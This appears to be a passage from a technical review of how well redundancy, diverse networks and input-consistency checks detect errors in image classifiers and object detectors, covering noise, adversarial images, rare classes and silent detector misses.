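Distance cancels out because an object's width in the image and its shift between the two images shrink in the same proportion as it gets farther away. The two boxes around a car 1.8 metres wide have an IoU of 0.71 when the cameras are 0.3 metres apart and exactly 0.50, the matching threshold, when they are 0.6 metres apart. For a pedestrian half a metre wide, the IoU is only 0.25 at the smaller spacing. Without shifting the boxes to correct for this, the comparison would count a perfectly detected pedestrian as both a miss and a false box.

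The false miss lowers coverage by hiding a recovery that the side camera made, while the false box raises coverage by lengthening the list. The published totals don't separate the two effects, so a stereo check with proper mapping could do better or worse than the camera figures suggest. The mismatch explains why merging the cameras' boxes always lowered precision. The best result for two cameras was 0.436, compared with 0.580 for two detectors.

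The study also never varies cameras and detectors together, and all its images come from one simulated town.

### Altered digits and road signs

Classifiers avoid the problem of matching boxes. Machida (2019), in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits, and it mislabelled 109 of 10,000 test images. He then ran it on altered copies of the images and ran other classifiers on the originals. His coverage and certainty figures can be used to work out what each would contribute to a monitor.

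| Second version | Errors it labelled correctly, of 109 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Same network, weak noise added | 16 | 35 |
| Same network, image rotated by 20 degrees | 33 | 615 |
| Same network, image shifted by 2 pixels | 39 | 323 |
| Random forest | 27 | 211 |
| Support vector machine | 36 | 223 |
| Network without convolutional layers | 53 | 99 |
| Larger convolutional network | 63 | 43 |

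The middle column slightly undercounts the errors a comparison would catch, because two versions can also disagree when both are wrong. The larger network corrected the most errors and raised far fewer false alarms than the shift or rotation. Noise raised the fewest false alarms but corrected only 16 errors.

Surprisingly, the two methods that least resemble a neural network did worse than the other networks. The random forest made 293 errors, including 82 of the convolutional network's 109. A very different design does little good if it fails on most of the images the network gets wrong and also on some it gets right.

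Using all three altered copies corrected 66 of the 109 errors but raised 864 false alarms. Using both other networks corrected 80, with 125 false alarms. The other networks also corrected more errors on 2,520 photographs of Belgian road signs. The convolutional network made 130 errors on these, of which 87 remained in all four views and 64 remained across the three networks.

The convolutional network got three of the 45 stop signs in that test wrong, and it repeated all three errors in every altered copy. It also mislabelled altered copies of 29 signs that it had recognised in the original, mostly because of the rotation. The network without convolutional layers made almost twice as many errors on road signs overall, but it recognised every stop sign. A monitor that compared the two networks would have caught all three errors with no false alarms, although three errors are too few to support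 a general rule.

Machida concludes that diverse versions are mainly useful for detecting errors. Letting them vote can make the output worse. He estimates that a majority vote among the convolutional network, the random forest and the support vector machine would be right 98.07% of the time, compared with 98.91% for the convolutional network alone, because the two weaker classifiers often outvote the convolutional network when it is right.

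### Changing the network and the input together

A designer who has both a second network and a second view can give each network a different view. Wen and Machida (2023), in *Characterizing Reliability of Three-version Traffic Sign Classifier System through Diversity Metrics*, tested this on five collections of road signs. They used three networks, LeNet, AlexNet and ResNet50, and three inputs: the original image, a noisy copy and a copy rotated by five degrees. They recommend giving each network its own input.

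Their model for two versions shows where the extra benefit comes from. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the error rates of the two networks, with the first at least as high as the second. Let α be the share of the first network's errors that the second also makes on the same input, and β the probability that the first network, having failed on one view, would also fail on the other. Then

$$P(\text{both err}) = p_1\left[\beta\alpha + (1-\beta)\,\frac{p_2-\alpha p_1}{1-p_1}\right]$$

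The first network fails on its view with probability *p*₁. With probability β, the first network would also get the second view wrong, and in that case the second network fails on it with probability α. Otherwise, the second network fails at its lower rate for inputs that the first network handles correctly.

In Machida's digit experiment, the larger network shared 46 of the convolutional network's 109 errors, so α is 0.42. The convolutional network repeated 93 of the 109 after noise was added, so β is 0.85. The model predicts about 39 joint errors in 10,000 images if the larger network processes the noisy copy, compared with 46 from changing only the network and 93 from changing only the input.

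This prediction is probably too optimistic. The model uses the same α whether or not the second view is difficult for the first network, but an image that the first network gets wrong in both views is probably hard for the second network too. Wen and Machida found that their models mostly predicted reliability to within 1.7 percentage points of the measured values, but were less accurate for one network on three inputs. Even an error of 1.7 points is large for a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time.

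In *Using Diversities to Model the Reliability of N-version Machine Learning System*, Machida notes that in practice nobody knows exactly which inputs a network will get wrong, so designers have to use labelled samples to estimate how much the errors overlap. In the road-sign tests, fewer than a few thousand samples were enough for good estimates on some collections.

### Separately trained networks also share errors

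The errors of these classifiers are far from independent. Machida's two convolutional networks had 46 errors in common among 10,000 digits, when about one would be expected if their errors were independent. The random forest and the first network shared 82 errors, compared with an expected three or so. Some handwritten digits are ambiguous to any classifier, and all of these classifiers learned from the same 60,000 examples.

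*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes a way to express this loss for programs written by AI. It calculates how much voting would improve reliability if failures were independent, then what fraction of that improvement voting achieves. The same calculation can be applied to Machida's three neural networks, which made 118 errors each on average. With independent errors, a majority vote would have cut this to about 4. Based on the published overlaps, it would have made 90 errors, achieving about a quarter of the possible improvement, while the best of the three networks made 89 by itself.

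Training networks on different data should make them differ more, but each then has less to learn from. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) tested this by splitting 60,000 training images into two halves and training the same network on each. In one of three configurations, the two networks recognised 99.42% and 99.56% of test images, and combining their outputs gave 99.57%, compared with 99.58% from training on all the images. The combined result was also slightly lower in the other two configurations.

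Larger networks may make the problem worse. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) built more than 1,000 ensembles from a pool of 304 networks. An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. Mixing different designs improved the averaged predictions slightly. Using more powerful networks improved them much more, even though those networks often gave more similar predictions.

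This is less discouraging for a monitor than it sounds, because accurate networks agree more partly by being right more often. Greater similarity over all images therefore doesn't prove that their remaining errors overlap more. But it is still a reason not to choose a weaker network just because it is different. Abe and colleagues also trained nearly 600 ensembles with methods that push the members' predictions apart or together. Pushing them apart helped small networks but harmed large ones, mainly because it disturbed confident predictions that were already right.

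### Averaging altered copies against averaging networks

Averaging one network's predictions over altered inputs can improve them almost as much as averaging the predictions of several networks. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) compared the two methods on ImageNet with the network ResNet50 in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*. They scored each method by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right class, after rescaling its confidence so that general overconfidence did not affect the comparison. One network averaged over random crops and mirrored copies scored close to an ensemble with the same number of runs.

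Combining the two approaches worked better still. Giving each network in the ensemble its own randomly cropped copy of the image required no extra runs and clearly improved every method on ImageNet. Strong ensembles improved less on the CIFAR collections. Ashukha and colleagues suggest that this is because tiny images allow less varied crops.

Two methods whose averaged predictions score equally well can still differ in how their individual predictions disagree. The score measures the quality of the final probabilities, and methods with different patterns of shared errors can reach the same score. Ashukha and colleagues also warn against comparing AUROCs for error detection between models, because each model makes different errors and the detection task therefore differs. Coverage partly avoids this problem if every comparison starts from the same first version, as in the tables above.

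Comparing one network's outputs on an image and its mirror image sometimes works better as a monitor than an ensemble, as it did for video-trained depth networks and on the small rover. Harmless differences between outputs, such as those caused by each depth network's arbitrary scale, can hide the useful disagreement, and separately trained networks have more sources of harmless difference.

Changing the input also takes fewer resources, since there is only one network to train, store and test. *Reliability and Performance Evaluation of Two-input Machine Learning Systems* (Wakigami, Machida and Phung-Duc, 2023) describes a classifier system that discards its output when the labels for two inputs differ. Response time and energy use increased less when both inputs went through one shared copy of the network than when two copies ran side by side.

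### Common causes in safety engineering

Safety engineers distinguish random hardware failures, such as a chip wearing out, from systematic failures, which come from a mistake in the design. Duplicating a part protects against random failures, because two chips rarely wear out at the same moment, but not against systematic ones, because both copies contain the same mistake. *Diverse Redundancy & Testability* (Saxena, 2021), a talk on car computers from the chipmaker NVIDIA, gives systematic faults as the reason for making redundant parts different.

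ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, requires an analysis of dependent failures when a safety argument relies on two parts being independent. Dependent failures are either common-cause failures, in which one event or root cause makes both parts fail, or cascading failures, in which one part's failure makes the other fail. By this reasoning, two runs of one network have an obvious common cause of failure, the weights they share, so engineers can't count them as two independent channels without evidence about how often they fail together.

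The same analysis applies to the alternatives:

| Cause of an error | One network, two cameras | Two networks, one camera | Two networks, two cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt on one lens | Affects one output | Affects both | Affects one output |
| A quirk of one network's weights | Affects both | Affects one output | Affects one output |
| An object missing from shared training data | Affects both | Affects both | Affects both |
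| A pedestrian in deep shadow | Affects both | Affects both | Affects both |

A second camera is therefore useful in a safety argument even if it exposes few of the network's errors, because it guards against faults in the first camera. Two networks with different designs can still share a gap in what they have learned if they were trained on the same pictures (third row), so avoiding this also requires different training data.

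deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose building AI systems from several modules that vote, and they recommend different designs and training data because identical copies could all fail in the same way. The voting methods they adapt need at least 3*f* + 1 modules to tolerate *f* faulty ones, so one faulty module requires four in total. That guarantee says nothing about a case in which one gap in the training data makes three of the four fail together.

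In one of their examples, four of five modules in a car classify an object on the road as a plastic bag, the fifth classifies it as a person, and the car drives on because the majority outvotes the fifth. The majority is right in this example, but if the four had been trained on the same data and shared an error, the vote would have suppressed the only correct output. A monitor that treated any disagreement as a reason to slow down would have raised an alarm.

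## Noisy images, manipulated images and rare classes

A network can mislabel an object because of a problem in the image, such as sensor noise, or in its training, such as too few examples of a class. Altering the image can remove some of the noise, but it doesn't change what the network learned. On ordinary test images, label stability provided almost no information beyond softmax confidence, because small changes to the image affected right and wrong predictions similarly when their margins were the same. Kalita and Singh expected stability to be more informative when something in the image had inflated the confidence, and they tested this on noisy and manipulated images.

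### Noise

CIFAR-10-C contains the CIFAR-10 test photographs with 19 kinds of digital damage, including noise, blur and weather effects, each at five strengths. Kalita and Singh ran 14 networks on it and measured over-confidence, the average confidence minus the share of correct labels. Over-confidence averaged 0.38 across the four kinds of noise. At that level, a network that labelled half of the noisy images correctly would have an average confidence of 88%.

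Noise also makes confidence less reliable in other kinds of model. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about photographs. The model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.684 on clean images and 0.588 under strong noise. On the 168 questions where damage to the image turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer led the right one by an average margin of 0.26, so not all of these errors were narrow.

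Blurring helps because it replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. This partly cancels noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel, while barely changing larger shapes. Based on its weights, the mild blur in the six-copy check reduces such noise by about 36%. A label will often change after blurring if it depended on the noise, but will usually stay the same if it depended on the object's shape. So when two noisy images have identical logits but only one is labelled correctly, blurring can still affect them differently.

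Comparing each noisy image with only its blurred copy gave an AUROC of 0.878, against 0.753 for the logit margin. The consistency score from all six copies improved on the logit margin's AUROC by only 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the kind of noise, so using the blurred copy alone worked better and needed two runs of the network instead of seven.

This advantage did not extend to most other kinds of damage. On blurred images the consistency score did about 0.04 worse than the margin, presumably because a second blur can't restore the detail the first one removed. On images with weather effects or digital damage it was about equal or worse. Across all 19 kinds, softmax confidence was slightly ahead, at 0.835 against 0.828.

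Kalita and Singh also trained a model to combine confidence with label stability and confidence deviation. Its improvement over confidence alone on noisy images depended heavily on the labelled images used to train it.

| Images used to train the combination | Gain in AUROC on noisy images |
|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | 0.13 |
| Other damage, including other kinds of noise | 0.067 |
| Other damage, but no noise | 0.002 |
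| Undamaged images only | 0.009 |

A combination trained on undamaged images tends to give consistency little weight, because consistency adds almost nothing on those images, and the resulting weights work poorly on noisy images. For blurred images, training on the other kinds of damage lowered the AUROC by 0.046.

The score from the blurred copy needs no trained combination of scores, but a designer still has to know when to rely on it. The designer could measure the noise first. Dario and colleagues describe a monitor that computes an image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixel values are) and amount of edges, and flags the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images. Strong noise should raise the entropy and the amount of edges, so such a monitor could switch on the blurred copy when it is likely to help. Nobody seems to have tested the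 two methods together.

Stronger versions of the six changes made the check worse on undamaged images. When Kalita and Singh used separate labelled images to choose the strength, the mildest setting performed best in 40 of 42 runs. A stronger blur might still work better on noisier images.

Confidence was also better than the consistency score at detecting damaged images. An alarm based on confidence had an average success rate of 94% across damaged and undamaged input, compared with 72% for one based on the consistency score. Confidence evidently falls when images get worse, even if it falls less than accuracy does.

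### Manipulated images

Someone can also alter an image deliberately, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. A photograph contains far more detail than a classifier needs to recognise its subject, and the manipulation often depends on that surplus. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) proposed detecting manipulated images by removing fine detail and checking whether the classifier's output changes. They removed detail by reducing the number of colour levels or by smoothing the image, for instance by replacing each pixel with the median of a small group of neighbours.

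The method works only if squeezing undoes the manipulation and leaves the output for ordinary images mostly unchanged. On CIFAR-10, median smoothing over two-by-two groups of pixels raised accuracy on manipulated images from 2% to 77% but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 95% to 89%. Xu and colleagues therefore kept the original output and used the smoothed copy only for comparison.

Their score adds up the changes in all the class probabilities:

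$$\text{score} = \sum_i |p_i - p_i'|$$

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of class *i* for the original image and *p*ᵢ′ the probability for the squeezed copy. It runs from 0 to 2. Suppose a manipulated stop sign gets probabilities of 0.95 for "speed limit" and 0.05 for "stop", and smoothing changes them to 0.10 and 0.90. The score is 0.85 + 0.85 = 1.70. An untouched sign whose probabilities move from 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.90 and 0.10 scores 0.10. When the check uses several squeezed copies, it takes the highest score.

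Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that no more than 5% of ordinary images exceeded it, which requires no examples of manipulated images. The check can fail if the squeezing is too strong. Reducing handwritten digits to black and white barely changes them, and comparing the network's outputs for the two versions detected 90% of successful manipulations. Reducing CIFAR-10 photographs to one bit per colour changed the outputs for ordinary images so much that the threshold rose to 1.9997, almost the maximum, and the check detected only 1%. The best combination of squeezed copies detected 98% for digits and about 85% for two collections of photographs. The attacks in these tests were not designed to evade the check.

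Kalita and Singh tested whether their six mild changes could also separate manipulated images from untouched ones. At the smallest attack size, where no pixel value changed by more than 2 out of 255, the consistency score had an AUROC of 0.83 and softmax confidence had 0.37. Confidence did worse than chance because the manipulation made the networks assign very high confidence to the wrong class, and for many manipulated images this was higher than for untouched ones. The consistency score was also much better at finding the wrong labels in a mixture of manipulated and untouched images, at 0.87 against 0.32.

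Measuring how far the same six changes moved the signals in the network's second-to-last layer worked better than comparing class probabilities, with an AUROC of 0.91. An attacker who knows about the check can evade it, but usually only by making the attack less successful.

### Rare classes

A classifier also learns how common each class is, which can make it mislabel rare objects in every view. In the retinal-scan collection, 47% of the training images showed healthy eyes and 8% showed drusen (deposits under the retina). The test set had equal numbers of each class. One network recognised 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong labels for them were as stable as its other labels.

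Kalita and Singh tested whether class frequency could cause this by removing most of the bird and cat images from CIFAR-10's training set and retraining a network's last layer. The test images stayed balanced. The last column shows how far the average consistency score exceeded accuracy over all ten classes.

| Bird and cat training images kept | Birds and cats recognised | Their label stability | Consistency minus accuracy |
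|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 77% | 0.87 | 0.060 |
| 10% | 48% | 0.81 | 0.101 |
| 2% | 9% | 0.82 | 0.175 |

Cutting the bird and cat classes to 2% lowered the share recognised by 68 percentage points but label stability by only 0.05. Nearly all the birds and cats had become shared errors. Even if every label change had affected a wrong prediction, the wrong labels would have stayed the same under about 80% of the alterations.

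These errors may be so stable because a classifier that has learned the training frequencies in effect adds a bonus to the logit of each common class. In the retinal scans, the bonus for healthy eyes over drusen is ln(0.472/0.080), or about 1.8. If the bonus is the same for an image and its altered copy, it cancels out of the change in the logits, so comparing the two can't reveal it.

A developer who knows the frequencies during use can remove this bias without retraining the network:

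$$z_i^{\text{new}} = z_i + \ln \pi_i^{\text{use}} - \ln \pi_i^{\text{train}}$$

Here *z*ᵢ is the logit for class *i*, and the two values of π are that class's shares of the data during use and in training. Suppose a scan gets logits of 3.0 for "healthy" and 1.5 for "drusen", and all four classes are equally common during use. The correction changes the logits to 2.36 and 2.64, so the label becomes "drusen".

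Across all the retinal networks, this correction raised the share of drusen scans recognised from 14% to 53%. It also reduced the gap between consistency and accuracy by about 40%, from 0.264 to 0.162. When Kalita and Singh estimated the class frequencies from unlabelled test scans instead of using the true frequencies, the gap shrank by only about 15%. On CIFAR-10, where they had created the imbalance themselves, the correction removed about 80% of the extra gap caused by the imbalance.

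The rest of the retinal gap remains unexplained. A network trained only on the medical scans also had a large gap, of 0.206, so the cause is probably not just that features learned from everyday photographs are unsuitable for scans. A quarter of the scan-only network's labels were wrong, yet it kept 95% of its labels when the scans were altered, compared with 91% for the pretrained version.

The gap can also disappear without the network recognising the rare class any better. It was close to zero for the two fully retrained networks on retinal scans with the same class frequencies as the training data. Few of those scans showed drusen, so errors on that class hardly affected the average. Similarly, if wheelchair users are as rare on the road as in a car's training images, a bias against recognising them may barely reduce overall accuracy. Developers therefore need to measure recognition separately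 for each class they care about.

### Too little training

Kalita and Singh's barely trained network had almost the same consistency score as the fully trained version. The scores were still close, at 0.937 and 0.942, when they were based on the change in all class probabilities instead of only the highest one.

The consistency score did expose a network with a different defect. When random dropout switched off 90% of the signals in the last layer during use, the score fell to 0.48 because the labels kept changing between runs. The barely trained network's labels were stable, and its problem showed instead in its confidence, which was far lower than its accuracy. Finding that mismatch takes labelled images, though a modest number would be enough for a difference this large.

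### Detectors that return nothing

A classifier has to name a class even for an image unlike anything in its training data. Agreement was not much help with such images. When Kalita and Singh mixed CIFAR-10 images with photographs of house numbers, the consistency score separated the two with an AUROC of 0.841, lower than the 0.890 for softmax confidence. An object detector can also fail by returning an empty list. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, use the term "silent failures" for cases where a detector confidently returns no result although objects are present.

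Detectors often report nothing when shown unfamiliar objects. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) took a detector trained on road scenes and ran it on photographs meant to contain only kinds of object outside its training classes. In one collection, it returned no box above its confidence threshold for 59% of the images. Researchers had been using these photographs to compare methods for recognising unfamiliar objects, but those methods score only the boxes that the detector reports. The published AUROCs for that collection therefore covered about 40% of its images and left out the objects that the detector missed.

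Montoya and colleagues then found that such methods detect about 14% of unfamiliar objects that are similar to those in training, such as a zebra for a detector trained on horses, and between 3% and 9% of the least similar ones. But detectors were also more likely to mistake the similar objects for a known class.

A car has to avoid a camel even if its detector, trained on ten road classes, is arguably working correctly when it ignores the animal. Some detectors learn to report unknown objects as a separate category. The best one tested in *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) found only 39.2% of the unknown objects on the most demanding benchmark.

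A monitor for silent failures needs a signal that exists even when the detector reports no box. In the runway system of Dario and colleagues, one monitor examines the internal signals behind each reported box, so it can't check an image for which the detector reports none. The absence of boxes still indicates a problem in that system, because its operating conditions require a fully visible runway in every image. A road can be empty, so a car's monitor can't treat every image without boxes as an error.

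Monitors trained on labelled misses can use the detector's signals for the whole image. *LFA* combines signals from several layers to predict whether the detector has missed anything in a frame. The comparison below is with a monitor trained only on the detector's confidence scores. BDD100K is a larger and more varied set of driving images than KITTI.

| Detector and images | AUROC, confidence scores | AUROC, internal signals |
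|---|---|---|
| DETR, KITTI | 0.854 | 0.912 |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0.735 | 0.842 |
| DETR, BDD100K | 0.798 | 0.805 |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 0.701 | 0.716 |

Internal signals helped on KITTI but added little on BDD100K. The confidence scores did far better here than in the laser-scan test by Yatbaz and colleagues, where ranking frames by the single highest score was worse than chance. Training a monitor on the scores may explain much of that difference, although the sensors and detectors also differed.

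Unfamiliarity alone predicts misses poorly in ordinary scenes. Yatbaz and colleagues measured how far each frame's internal signals lay from those of error-free training frames, and this distance had an AUROC of only 0.617. A monitor trained on the same signals with labelled misses reached 0.679 for single frames and 0.692 for sequences of four.

Zimmermann and colleagues add a second network, DINO, which learned general visual features from unlabelled images. Their monitor has four steps.

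1. Run the detector and keep its internal signals at three scales.
2. Run DINO on the same image.
3. Use trained layers to turn each network's signals into a list of 64 numbers.
4. Compare the two lists, and raise an alarm if they are not similar enough.

They trained these layers on photographs labelled by whether the detector had missed a person. On new photographs, the monitor predicted misses with an AUROC of 0.929, while the best method based on unfamiliarity reached 0.543. The detector found 64.3% of the people across all the images. When the monitor's threshold was set to reject 5% of the images in which the detector had missed no one, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the accepted images. The monitor doesn't locate the people the detector missed, so the car would still need a safe response to a rejected image.

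Comparing the two networks explains little of this monitor's improvement. Replacing the comparison with an ordinary classifier on the same combined signals lowered the result only from 84.5% to 83.7%. A monitor trained on DINO's signals alone reached 69.1%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from combining the detector's signals with DINO's and learning from labelled misses.

The improvement was smaller on unfamiliar kinds of image. Across six collections, including sketches, cartoons and bad weather, the share of people detected rose on average from 29.1% to 34.2%. In bad weather it rose from 66.1% to 71.4%, so more than a quarter of the people in accepted images were still missed. Running DINO also adds a delay, which Zimmermann and colleagues have not yet measured.

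The table compares the causes of error. Its last row is inferred from how detectors work, because these studies did not compare a detector's boxes across views of unfamiliar objects.

| Cause of error | Does the output change between views? | Does agreement add to confidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary but difficult image, for class labels | Sometimes, mostly when the margin is small | Almost nothing |
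| Noise | Often, especially after blurring | Yes, if the designer expects noise |
| Blurred image | Sometimes | No |
| Manipulation that takes no account of the check | Usually | Yes |
| Class that was rare in training | Seldom | No |
| Too little training | Seldom | No |
| Unfamiliar object that a detector ignores | Probably not | Probably not, and the object may have no confidence score either |
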